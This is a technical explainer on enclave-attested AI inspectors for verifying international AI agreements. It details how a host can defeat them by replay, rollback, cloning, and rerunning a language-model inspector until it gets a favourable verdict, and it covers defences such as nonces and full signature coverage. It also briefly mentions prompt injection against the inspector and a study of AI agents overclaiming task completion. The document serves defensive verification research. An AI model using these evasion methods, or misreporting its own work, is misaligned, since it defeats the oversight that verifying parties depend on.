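# Rollback, replay and selective rerunning of attested verification jobs

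## What an attested inspection job is and what its report proves

An attested inspection job is one run of an inspection program inside protected hardware, which then signs a record of the program's identity and verdict. It is meant for parties who distrust each other, when an outsider needs an answer from evidence that a state or company will not hand over.

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size without first testing it for dangerous abilities. One of them keeps its training logs secret because they would show its rival how it builds its models. Each month it gives the logs to an inspector, which is an AI model with a fixed prompt and fixed rules, and the inspector outputs "compliant" or "not compliant". The rival receives only the verdict and a signature, never the logs, and uses them to decide whether to keep following the agreement itself. The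 inspected state is the host, which owns and operates the machine and may badly want a favourable verdict. The rival is the verifying party. An AI developer could also be the host, with a regulator as the verifying party.

Something close to this already exists in prototype. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) had a language model answer true-or-false questions about 21 research codebases that were treated as private, though the protected hardware was emulated. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran a proprietary Google model on secret safety prompts inside real protected hardware on Google's cloud, so that the evaluators could test the model without showing Google the prompts or receiving the model's weights.

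### The hardware and what it signs

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a processor whose code and memory the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it generates at each start and destroys at each stop. Intel's SGX protects a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. This suits an AI inspector better because ordinary software runs there with little change. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor that runs the model.

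As the program loads, the chip computes its measurement, a cryptographic hash of the initial code and configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild enclave software from source, reports that SGX and SEV-SNP provide a single measurement, while TDX exposes five registers, four of which can change at run time. Rebuilding matters because a measurement is uninformative until somebody can match it to code they have read. Trask and colleagues achieved this only in part, because replacing all of Google's proprietary inference code was too large a job, and the evaluators accepted that they could not inspect some of it.

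The measurement also has to cover everything that shapes the verdict. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns about feature flags and environment variables that change how the program behaves but are not included in the hash. For an AI inspector, the hash should also include the weights and the prompt. This adds little time. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, needed about a minute to hash a model of seven to nine billion parameters, and did so only once, at startup.

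The attestation report is a hardware-signed statement containing this measurement. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Duddu and He write the basic form as σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce), where the nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and uses only once.

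Besides the measurement, the report has a short user-data field for the verdict, which the program itself fills in. In *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), the program hashes together a digest of the examined material, the audit's configuration and the verdict, and places the result in that field. If the host changed "not compliant" to "compliant" on the way out, the verdict would no longer match the hash.

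Sealing lets an enclave keep data across restarts. The enclave encrypts the data with a key that the hardware derives from a machine secret and the program's identity, then stores the encrypted file on the host's disk. Other programs cannot open the file, but *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a second copy of the same program on the same machine can. No copy can check whether the file the host returns is the latest one.

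### One job from launch to verdict

In the running example, a careful version of the March inspection goes like this:

1. The two states agree on the inspector's code, weights, prompt and rules. The verifying party builds the program from source and computes the measurement it expects.
2. The host launches the inspector, and the chip measures each layer of software as it loads.
3. The inspector generates a new key pair and requests a report whose user-data field covers the public key and the verifying party's nonce.
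4. The verifying party checks the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement and the nonce. It can now open an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
5. The host delivers the March logs. The inspector hashes them, and the model reads them and reaches a verdict.
6. The inspector hashes the log digest, the rules and the verdict together, and the chip signs a report with that hash in the user-data field.
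7. The host forwards the verdict and the report, and the verifying party recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

Real designs drop or alter some of these steps. Imamura's certificates contain no nonce, because a developer produces them once, before deployment, and then reuses them. Duddu and He have the hardware sign only once, to certify a key kept inside the enclave, and use that key for every later signature. This cut the signing overhead roughly 24-fold on one of their tasks. It also means that one hardware report can support any number of verdicts, so the number of runs can't be determined by counting hardware reports.

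### What the host controls

The enclave keeps the host out of the program's memory. Nearly everything around the program stays in the host's hands:

- Starting and stopping. The host decides when the inspector runs and can cut the power at any moment, including the moment before a verdict leaves the machine.
- Copying. It can launch as many instances of the same program as its hardware will hold.
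- The disk. It cannot read a sealed file, but it can keep every old version and hand back whichever it likes.
- The network. It can drop, delay or reorder any message between the inspector and the outside.
- The clock. A program that takes the date from its machine takes it from the host. In Rowstron's protocol the inspected party itself writes the time into the signed ticket that opens a session.
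- Inputs and outputs. It chooses which logs go in, how often, and which signed verdicts it passes on.

Wilde and colleagues treat nearly all of this as the standard threat model for enclaves, in which the adversary controls memory, storage and communication and can launch any number of instances, but cannot break the hardware. This matches cloud practice, where, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes, operators who cannot get into a protected machine can usually still shut it down, duplicate it or reconfigure it through an administrative interface.

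Trask and colleagues give a much shorter list, in which the party that launches the enclave gains only one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. The two positions are compatible because they assume different parties hold the inputs. In a double-blind evaluation, the outside evaluator holds the secret prompts and releases them only into an enclave that it has just checked, so a host that started a second copy would have nothing to run in it. In the treaty case, the host already has the logs and both sides know the inspector's code, so the host can run the whole job alone as often as it likes.

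### What the report settles and what it leaves open

A valid report establishes that genuine hardware loaded exactly this code, and that the code produced this verdict on an input with this hash. This rules out an altered inspector, an edited verdict and a verdict taken from different logs.

Attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code is any good, so the verdict may still be wrong. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states this limit in its account of enclaves that relay traffic to language models. Attestation also doesn't prove that the logs are genuine, since the host supplied them. Even with good inspection code and genuine logs, the signature over code and verdict does not establish when the run took place, how many runs there were, which saved state the program started from, or what other verdicts it produced.

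A host can exploit the gap in four ways:

- In a replay, the host answers April's request with March's signed report.
- In a rollback, the inspector has sealed a note that it already judged the March logs, and the host restarts it from an older file that lacks the note.
- In cloning, the host launches a second instance of the inspector, with the same measurement, and gives the March logs to both.
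- In selective rerunning, the host puts the March logs through the inspector ten times, gets nine verdicts of "not compliant" and one of "compliant", and forwards the one.

Wilde and colleagues describe rollback and cloning in notation that shows how similar they are. The program's state after each input is a function f of its previous state and that input. Starting from s₀, inputs i₁ and i₂ delivered in order produce s₁ = f(s₀, i₁) and then s₂ = f(s₁, i₂). If the host restores s₀ before delivering i₂, the program ends in state f(s₀, i₂). It reaches the same state if the host sends i₂ to a clone that never received i₁. Rollback requires an old file and cloning requires only a second launch, but both give the host a genuine, correctly measured inspector that has no trace of the earlier job.

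Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains and found new cloning attacks on three platforms in live use. On one of them, Ten, an operator could launch extra enclaves to raise its chance of being drawn to propose the next batch of transactions, and Ten's rollback protection did not prevent this. They also observe that an enclave that keeps no state is immune to rollback, but that if its computation is random, the host can still start several clones and keep the output it prefers.

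Rerunning a job to get a better verdict is more useful to a host the more the verdict varies from run to run, and a language model's verdict can vary a good deal, as Rowstron's test suggests. Three of the test's questions concerned only the code: whether it looked complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Rowstron ran the audit twice on each of the 21 codebases, the second time giving the questioning side the wrong research paper, which should not have mattered for those three questions. Of the 63 answers, 18 changed. Swapping the papers also changed the follow-up questions, so this is not a clean measurement of rerunning. Rowstron judged the changed answers to be the borderline ones, which are the cases a host under suspicion would want to rerun.

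An ordinary attestation report does not provide the three guarantees needed against the four attacks. Freshness means that the verdict is recent, uniqueness means that only one instance could have produced it, and completeness means that nobody is withholding another verdict on the same job. A replay breaks freshness, a clone breaks uniqueness, and selective rerunning breaks completeness, even if the verdict is fresh. Rollback mostly helps an attacker carry out the other attacks, because it defeats an inspector's check against judging the same logs twice.

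The analysis of all four attacks assumes that nobody has extracted the hardware's signing keys. A host with such a key can sign "compliant" over any measurement without running an inspector. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers recovered signing keys by tapping the memory bus with equipment costing under a thousand dollars, and therefore recommends that a neutral third party own the machine. A treaty host would have the physical access this attack requires, because it has its own hardware in its own building. Replay, rollback, cloning and rerunning are still worth studying separately, because better chips would not remove them.

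### Enclaves in proposals to verify AI agreements

Interest in enclaves comes from a political difficulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check that rivals do the same, but this means checking models, data and code that no state wants to expose. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. One of their remedies is a data centre that both sides have verified and that runs privacy-preserving computations on the evidence.

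Purely cryptographic methods could in principle do the same job without trusted chips, but they require too much computation to be practical for large models. Duddu and He cite one such system that needs about five minutes to produce a single token, roughly a word fragment, from a seven-billion-parameter model. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their enclave below 5 percent. Gloria Z argues that technology companies already build enclaves into private AI products because customers want privacy, so a treaty could use technology that the market has already paid for.

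The proposals differ in how much work the enclave does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would use an enclave to hash a model's weights and code, to confirm that the model a developer tested is the one it trained and deployed, and estimates that this will be feasible in one to four years. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run whole safety benchmarks inside enclaves. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* runs an open language model inside the enclave as the judge, and *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues more generally for using such a model as a trusted third party, provided it keeps no state.

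Other authors are more wary of the chips. Baker and colleagues list on-chip security as one of six layers of verification. They think it could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but they say its severe, unsolved problems include untrusted suppliers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an architecture meant to work without mutually trusted chips.

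This literature pays much less attention to reruns than to secrecy. Gloria Z raises a related concern, that a host whose enclave passes every check could start a second virtual machine beside it, with a different model or no monitoring. Baker and colleagues separate checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. Both sources are concerned with hidden work on the chips, such as a secret training run. Ten inspections of the same logs would use so little computing that they could go unnoticed in either the checks on declared computing or the search for undeclared computing.

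The inspected party starts the inspector, receives each verdict and must countersign it before the inspector issues the certificate. It could therefore stop the job after an unwelcome verdict, blame a crash and start again with an inspector that by design keeps nothing from earlier runs. Rowstron calls prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in the files to sway the model, the only line of attack open to the inspected party, but the protocol seems to allow this one too.

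Trask and colleagues open their paper with an example of selection in ordinary benchmarking. An AI company tested 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. Their enclave addresses a different problem, the leaking of test prompts.

Imamura points out that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a certificate means that this audit "produced these results", not that "no audit ever failed". Imamura advises the relying party to prescribe the audit configuration in advance. This stops a host from trying different rules until it finds lenient ones, and it may be enough for a checker that always returns the same answer on the same input. But an AI inspector that samples its answers at random can return different verdicts under the same prescribed configuration, so the host can rerun it until it gets the verdict it wants.

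## Running the inspector many times and showing one verdict

In selective rerunning, a host runs the agreed inspector on the same evidence several times, reads the verdicts and discloses only the ones it likes. The code, weights, prompt, rules and logs are identical in every run, but the verdicts can vary by chance because a language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw.

The host in the running example can rerun the inspector until it gets the verdict it wants, without forging a report. It launches the inspector on the March logs and gets a signed "not compliant" report. It deletes the report and launches the inspector again. Each launch starts clean, so the host needs no saved file from an earlier run. Each report has a genuine signature, the expected measurement and the right hash of the logs, and the host can give the verifying party's latest nonce to every run. As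 soon as a run ends in "compliant", the host forwards that report, which passes every check because it accurately describes that run.

Running the inspector many times and showing one verdict works only if the verdict can change from run to run, the host sees it before the verifying party does, and the verifying party cannot count the runs. In the treaty case, the last two conditions hold unless somebody designs the inspection to prevent them. Whether the first holds depends on the model and the evidence.

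### The chance of at least one false pass

Let p be the false-pass probability, which is the chance that one run clears a party that is in violation. A single run catches the violator with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all N of them catch it with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one false pass) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each run has a probability p = 0.05 of passing, the violator has a 64% chance of at least one pass in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 60. It can stop at the first pass, which takes 20 runs on average, so it doesn't have to choose the number of runs in advance.

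With a more accurate inspector, the host needs more runs, but the problem remains. For a 95% chance of success, the host needs roughly 3/p runs, where p is the chance of success on each run. That is about 60 runs when p is 0.05 and about 3,000 when p is 0.001.

The same runs would be strong evidence if the host had to disclose them all. Suppose the two states agree to eleven independent runs and accept the majority verdict. With p = 0.05, a violator would get six or more passes about six times in a million. If it can instead show only the best of the eleven, it succeeds 43% of the time.

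### What a selected pass is worth as evidence

A verdict is useful to the verifying party to the extent that compliant and violating hosts get different verdicts. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of seeing a pass from a compliant host by the chance of seeing one from a violator. If compliant hosts pass 95% of the time and violators 5%, a pass from a single run favours compliance by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. A verifying party that began at even odds should then be 95% confident that the host complied.

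The table shows what happens if any host may run the inspector up to N times and show its best verdict.

| Runs allowed | Chance that a violator can show a pass | What a pass is worth | Confidence in compliance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |

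The first extra run nearly halves the value of a pass as evidence of compliance. At 60 runs almost every host can show a pass, so a pass is almost worthless to the verifying party. If compliant hosts run the inspector only once while violators run it 60 times, violators are slightly more likely than compliant hosts to show a pass.

The verifying party usually won't know N, and merely suspecting reruns makes a pass weaker evidence. Suppose it thinks that one violator in ten would rerun the job 60 times and that everyone else runs it once. A violator's overall chance of showing a pass is then about 14%, and a pass favors compliance by less than 7 to 1. This also weakens the pass of an honest host that ran the inspector once, because its report looks exactly like a selected one.

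Honest hosts also have a reason to rerun the inspector. If it wrongly fails a compliant party 5% of the time, that party has a 46% chance of at least one false failure in twelve monthly inspections. Any workable agreement therefore needs a way to handle disputed failures, and a dishonest host can try to use it as an excuse for its own reruns.

### Picking the best score

Some inspectors give a score instead of a pass or fail. If F(x) is the chance that one run scores x or less, the chance that N independent runs all score x or less is F(x)^N. The expected best score therefore rises with N, quickly at first and then more slowly. For scores that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is about μ + 0.56σ for two runs, μ + 1.54σ for ten, μ + 1.87σ for 20 and μ + 2.32σ for 60.

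In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. When the models scored the same answer repeatedly on a ten-point scale, the standard deviation σ was about 0.6 points. If an inspector has that spread, the pass mark is 8 and a host's logs deserve a 7, one run reaches 8 about 5% of the time. The expected best score is 8.1 from 20 runs and 8.4 from 60, so the host can expect to pass even though its logs fall a point short.

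### When reruns give the same answer

The formula treats every run as an independent draw with the same p, which is often wrong for a language model. An inspector with an average p of 0.05 might have a 5% chance of clearing any given violator on each run, or it might clear the same 5% of violators every time and never clear the rest. In the second case, rerunning doesn't help any violator, and the overall chance of passing stays at 5% for any N.

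Most inspectors probably fall between these extremes. If an inspector always catches 90% of violations and has a 50% chance of passing each of the rest on any run, its average p is still 0.05, but 60 runs raise the overall chance of a false pass only to 10%, compared with the formula's 95%. For a given average p, differences between cases can only lower the result, so the formula gives an upper limit for violators as a group. It can still badly understate the danger from one violator whose case is a close call. In this example, that host passes half the time on the first try and 97% of the time within five.

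*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives in all 15 random samples and in its most likely response. An inspector that makes such an error about the March logs clears the host without reruns. The verifying party is protected when the inspector is just as consistently right, even if that party cannot control the number of runs.

### How much AI verdicts vary in practice

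In the study closest to a compliance inspection, *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four AI judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether two workplace writing tools had followed their instructions, for example by staying under a word limit. Encouragingly, repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. The stated reasons were much less stable, agreeing in as few as 19% of runs on questions that required counting. If an inspector's report includes its reasoning, a host could therefore rerun the job to get a more reassuring explanation, even if the verdict never changes.

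Other recent results also show high stability. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent the same 50 items twice to each of five models that return a choice with a probability. Four made the same choice both times on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of items. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each, deciding whether the agent had admitted leaving a task incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed on 91% of the records, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

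Verdicts change mostly in close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one decision model five times on a set of graded chemistry answers. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all of them in cases where the model gave a probability near one half. Yagubyan's judges departed from their usual verdict 13.6% of the time on average, but for the median question the rate was 4 to 6%. The verdict never changed on roughly three questions in ten, while 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. At a rate of 20%, ten independent runs would produce at least one departure from the usual verdict 89% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and varied which one came first, so these figures are probably higher than an ordinary inspection would give.

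The largest of these experiments also shows this clustering. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran four judges ten times on standard benchmarks. On one benchmark of 5,000 comparisons, two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed 4.9% of the time. Only 12.5% of the comparisons produced a split verdict across the ten runs, whereas about 23% would have if all had been equally uncertain. In those split cases, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so a host with such a case would rarely need many attempts to get the verdict it wanted.

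Ayyagari ran all four judges at temperature zero, which should remove randomness by making the model choose its most likely word every time. Runs still disagreed, at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Yagubyan's test, temperature zero cut the rate of unusual verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Neither author isolated the cause, but both suspect the serving system, where tiny rounding differences can depend on which other requests the processor handles at the same moment.

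The choice of system can matter even more than repetition. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), an open model given the same prompt and cases on two serving systems gave different verdicts on 22% of the cases, again without deliberate randomness. An agreement that accepts several software or hardware set-ups would let a host try them all. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the model's random draws, would not prevent this.

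Open-ended judgements vary most. On a benchmark of general conversation, the most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *ARIA* (2026) is closer to an inspector that explores evidence by itself. It used an AI agent to test car infotainment software, running each of six scenarios five times. 83% of runs agreed with the usual result, and most of the variation came from runs that broke down without reaching a verdict. A host could therefore plausibly blame a crash for a missing report.

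None of these studies measured p for violators who were trying to pass, and several tested only judgments of which of two answers was better. They suggest that reruns would help a host very little if its violation is blatant but a great deal if it is borderline. A consistent inspector is also not necessarily a good one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after allowing for their general medical knowledge.

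Pooling many small verdicts makes the overall result more stable. Individual verdicts changed in Ayyagari's test, but no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed in any rerun by any of the four judges, because each total combined hundreds of comparisons. An inspector that decides 500 narrow questions and adds up the answers should be harder to flip than one that reads everything and gives a single opinion, unless the total falls near the pass mark.

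### Enclaves that let the host choose an output

Security researchers had already described this attack on enclaves that make random selections. Three cases from Wilde and colleagues show how it gets past defences against rollback to old state.

Proof of Useful Work is a scheme for choosing who adds the next block to a blockchain. A participant runs a task for a paying client inside an enclave, instead of solving a puzzle that has no other use. The enclave draws a random number that decides whether the participant may propose a block. The signed result includes the hash of the current block, so a result based on an old block can't be used. But the participant can give the same task and current block to two enclaves and get two draws. If one draw wins with probability w, at least one of k draws wins with probability 1 − (1 − w)^k, which is the same as the false-pass formula.

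FastKitten runs contracts for Bitcoin users inside an enclave owned by one host. In each round, every user signs both an input and the contract's previous state, and the enclave continues only if its own state matches. This check exposes a host that restores an old state. In a lottery contract, however, the host can copy the current state into a second enclave and feed both the same signed inputs. Both accept, because the state is the latest one. They draw different winners, and the host forwards whichever result it likes. The users receive a properly signed outcome and have no evidence that there was another.

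In Ten's election, each enclave gets a random number, and the enclave with the lowest number proposes the next batch of transactions. Ten charges a registration fee for each enclave, to make extra entries expensive, and forces each enclave to do a slow calculation when it restarts. Wilde and colleagues got around the fee by registering one enclave and then cloning it. An operator running one enclave against nine others should have a one in ten chance of winning, but running ten clones would raise that to ten in nineteen, or 53%. The researchers got two clones working behind one registration on a local test network, but they could not measure how many extra elections an operator would win because Ten's unfinished code did not yet return the random numbers.

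Although these programs are random by design and an inspector is random only as a side effect of how language models generate text, the host has the same opportunity in both cases. The inspected party has an easier task than Ten's operator, since it needs one favourable result and has no competitors.

### Attestable Audits

The problem can arise in *Attestable Audits*, a system by Schnabl and colleagues that runs AI safety benchmarks in enclaves. A developer may first have an enclave compress its model and produce a signed record linking the compressed version to the original. The developer then sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends that enclave the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result to a public log, with an attestation tying the result to the model and the test. Finally, a user who sends the model a prompt can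 check that the reply comes from the model that received that result.

The team tested a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, using 500 prompts per benchmark. They ran it in three set-ups, one inside an enclave and two outside.

| Set-up | Accuracy on a knowledge test | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 52.6% | 2.0% |
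| No enclave, 8 cores | 48.6% | 1.7% |

Schnabl and colleagues attribute these small differences to random sampling. They amount to four percentage points of accuracy, or 20 questions out of 500. With a pass mark of 50%, two set-ups would pass and one would fail. The machines differed and the paper gives one result for each, so this is not a clean test of rerunning. The different machines may also have contributed to the differences, because the listed settings include a fixed seed, which should have made the sampling repeatable on identical hardware.

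The paper says its protocols leave out details such as replay prevention that are "important for real-world implementations". That is reasonable for a prototype, but replay prevention alone would not stop someone from selecting among reruns, since every rerun produces a new and genuine result.

The design offers some protection that the treaty example lacks. The auditor encrypts its questions for one particular enclave, so a developer who starts another cannot run the test until the auditor sends the questions again. This protection fails if the auditor is willing to keep resending them for a client. The last step may also be weak, because the enclave depends on its host to carry the result to the public log, and the paper's threat model excludes attacks that block messages. A host could block a bad result, report a fault and ask for another attempt.

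### Selective disclosure on a public leaderboard

AI developers already select among evaluation results when the rules permit it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

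Choosing the best of 27 different models is partly legitimate, because some really are better. To separate luck from quality, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, a gap well within the noise given each score's margin of error of about 20 points, yet four other models ended up between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

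The paper also proves that the expected best of several noisy scores is higher than the expected score of a single submission. Its estimate of the size of this effect is less dependable, because it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in simulation in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The researchers did not have the private scores of Meta's versions, so the benefit to Meta is unknown. The paper discloses that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

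Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions. Attestation would not have helped, because Meta could have attached a valid hardware signature to each of its 27 results and still shown only one.

### Whether the cost of reruns would deter a host

Rerunning an inspection takes time and money, but most AI inspections cost too little for the expense to keep N small. Ayyagari's two pilot studies involved about 3,700 judgements and cost about $33, or less than a cent per judgement. Those were short comparisons, and a month of training logs would take far more reading.

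Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in their enclave on ordinary processors and $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. At those prices, an inspection that uses 100 million tokens would cost roughly $5,800 or $120 per run, and sixty runs would cost $348,000 or $7,200. A host that allows itself up to 60 runs but stops at the first passing verdict would need only about 19 on average. The price on protected graphics processors should be much closer to the lower figure, because Trask and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 5 percent.

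Time is an equally weak barrier to running the inspector repeatedly. At the enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, writing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours. Sixty runs in a row would take 38 days, too long for a monthly deadline, but 60 clones running in parallel would finish in about 15 hours.

Cost matters more when p is very small and the violation is clear. If p were one in 10,000, a host would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of success. At $120 each, those runs would cost $3.6 million, which might deter a company but perhaps not a state hiding a forbidden training run. An inspection that had to repeat part of the training would be expensive enough to discourage even a few reruns. An inspector that only reads logs is appealing largely because it is cheap, but this also makes each extra attempt cheap for the host.

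## Freshness: showing that a verdict is not an old one

A host that already holds a favourable verdict can skip the reruns and present the old verdict again. Suppose a data centre passes its inspection in March, starts a forbidden training run in April and faces another inspection in June. If the host resends the March report in June, the signature is still valid, the measurement still matches the expected one and the verdict is still "compliant". The report contains a hash of the March logs, but the verifying party has seen neither month's logs, so it cannot tell which month the hash belongs to.

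Freshness, the defence against this replay, means that the verifying party can place the verification run within an agreed recent period, such as the past day. A fresh verdict may still be out of date, because the host can start a forbidden training run an hour after an honest pass. *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, states that some gap after the verification run will always remain and that the goal is only to make it as short as the verifying party requires.

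Designers can easily overlook freshness. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security review of enclaves that run AI features for WhatsApp users, lists the lack of freshness guarantees among its eight high-severity findings. The server's attestation report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's device. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and encryption keys and replayed them indefinitely. A treaty host doesn't need to break in, because it received the March report legitimately.

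### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

The IETF document describes three ways to establish when an enclave produced a report: timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers.

With timestamps, the enclave writes the time into the report before the chip signs it, and the verifying party compares it with its own clock. It accepts the report if

time received − time signed < threshold

where the threshold allows for the largest difference it will tolerate between the two clocks. This needs only one message, but it also needs a clock that the host cannot set. Many enclaves have none and rely on the host's. In March, the host could set its clock to June, run the inspector on logs that are still innocent and keep the post-dated pass until it needs it.

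An outside timestamping service can replace the missing clock. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes enclaves in which a language model scores research proposals. Each signed record includes a timestamp from a trusted authority, and the host cannot obtain a timestamp for a future date.

If the nonce that the verifying party sent comes back in the signed report, that party knows the report was signed after its request, and the two sides do not need synchronised clocks. The drawbacks are an extra round trip and the need to remember every nonce that is still awaiting an answer. The method fails if the host can guess a nonce in advance or if the verifying party accepts the same nonce twice. A nonce also proves freshness only to the party that chose it. A third state that reads the report a year later could check a timestamp, but it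 cannot tell whether the nonce was new when it was sent.

An epoch identifier is a value that a distributor broadcasts at intervals, and every report includes the latest one. Only the distributor needs a clock. A treaty body that oversees 500 data centres could publish one value each morning instead of tracking 500 nonces. But because every report in an epoch includes the same value, a report from the start of the epoch still passes at its end. With monthly epochs, a pass from 1 June would be accepted until 30 June.

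An attacker who can alter the broadcasts can also keep all the participants in one epoch forever. Authenticating the broadcasts prevents this, and a channel that detects missing or reordered messages protects against those problems too. Neither measure stops an attacker from delaying a broadcast, which can make a verifying party accept a report from a past epoch as current.

For two states with one inspection a month, nonces seem the best choice. The extra round trip takes almost no time compared with an inspection that lasts hours, and the verifying party does not have to trust anyone else's clock or broadcasts.

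### The nonce exchange

Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, specify such an exchange for devices that apply for digital certificates. Adapted to the June inspection, it has five steps:

1. The host asks for a nonce and says what length its hardware needs, from 8 to 64 bytes. A nonce of the wrong length makes the attestation fail.
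2. The verifying party draws a random nonce, records it with the name of the site, the time and an expiry time, and sends it. The nonce does not have to be secret.
3. The host passes the nonce to the inspector, which generates a new key pair, reads the June logs and reaches a verdict. The chip signs a report that covers the nonce and the verdict.
4. The host returns the report before the nonce expires.
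5. The verifying party checks the signature and the measurement. It then looks up the nonce, confirms that it has neither expired nor already served for another report, and marks it as used before acting on the verdict.

The nonce must be unpredictable so that the host can't prepare reports in advance. The IETF's standard for attestation tokens and Tschofenig et al. both require at least 64 bits of entropy. With 64 bits, a host that prepares M reports with different guessed nonces has an M/2⁶⁴ chance of having the right one, or about one in 18 trillion for a million reports. If the verifying party used the inspection date as the nonce, a single report prepared in March would be enough.

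The verifying party must also never issue or accept the same nonce twice. If a faulty random number generator repeated the March nonce in June, the March report would pass the June check. Two offices that keep separate records could each accept the same report once, so they need a shared list of used nonces.

The nonce must stay valid for longer than an honest inspection takes, which is most of a day if the inspection takes 15 hours. Tschofenig and colleagues also advise limiting the number of unanswered nonces, mainly so that attackers cannot fill the server's memory with requests. For inspections, the limit also gives the host fewer open challenges to work on at once.

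A new signature can cover old data. Tschofenig and colleagues give the example of a measurement of start-up software, which changes only when somebody updates that software, however recent the nonce is. The problem is worse if an inspector asks for the nonce only at the end of its work. The host could let it judge the innocent logs in March, pause the machine, and resume it in June to attach a new nonce to the old verdict. The agreed code should therefore open the logs only after it receives the nonce. An inspector that uses an outside timestamp should likewise get it before reading the logs.

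The host can also give the inspector the March logs again in June. The verifying party cannot detect this from the nonce, because the run itself is recent and only the logs are old. It needs a separate check on the logs. For example, it could require the host to hand over a hash of them at the end of each month.

If an agency checks the report and issues its own certificate for the host to show to other states, the host can replay that certificate too. In the IETF document's version of this arrangement, the agency supplies a nonce for the report and the final recipient supplies another for the certificate.

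### What the signature must cover

A nonce shows the age only of what the same signature covers. If the signature leaves something out, the host can combine a genuine report with material from elsewhere.

| Missing from the signature | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Present the March report in June |
| Input hash | Run the inspector on another site's harmless logs and claim that the verdict is about its own |
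| Verdict | Change "not compliant" to "compliant" on the way out |
| Session key | Attach the report to a connection that ends in the host's own software |

The inspector can cover them all with one hash in the report's user-data field:

r = H(nonce ‖ H(logs) ‖ H(rules) ‖ verdict ‖ public key)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins values end to end. Attestation tokens can also have separate fields for some of these items. For example, a draft by Mihalcea (2026) puts the public key and the nonce in different fields of one signed token.

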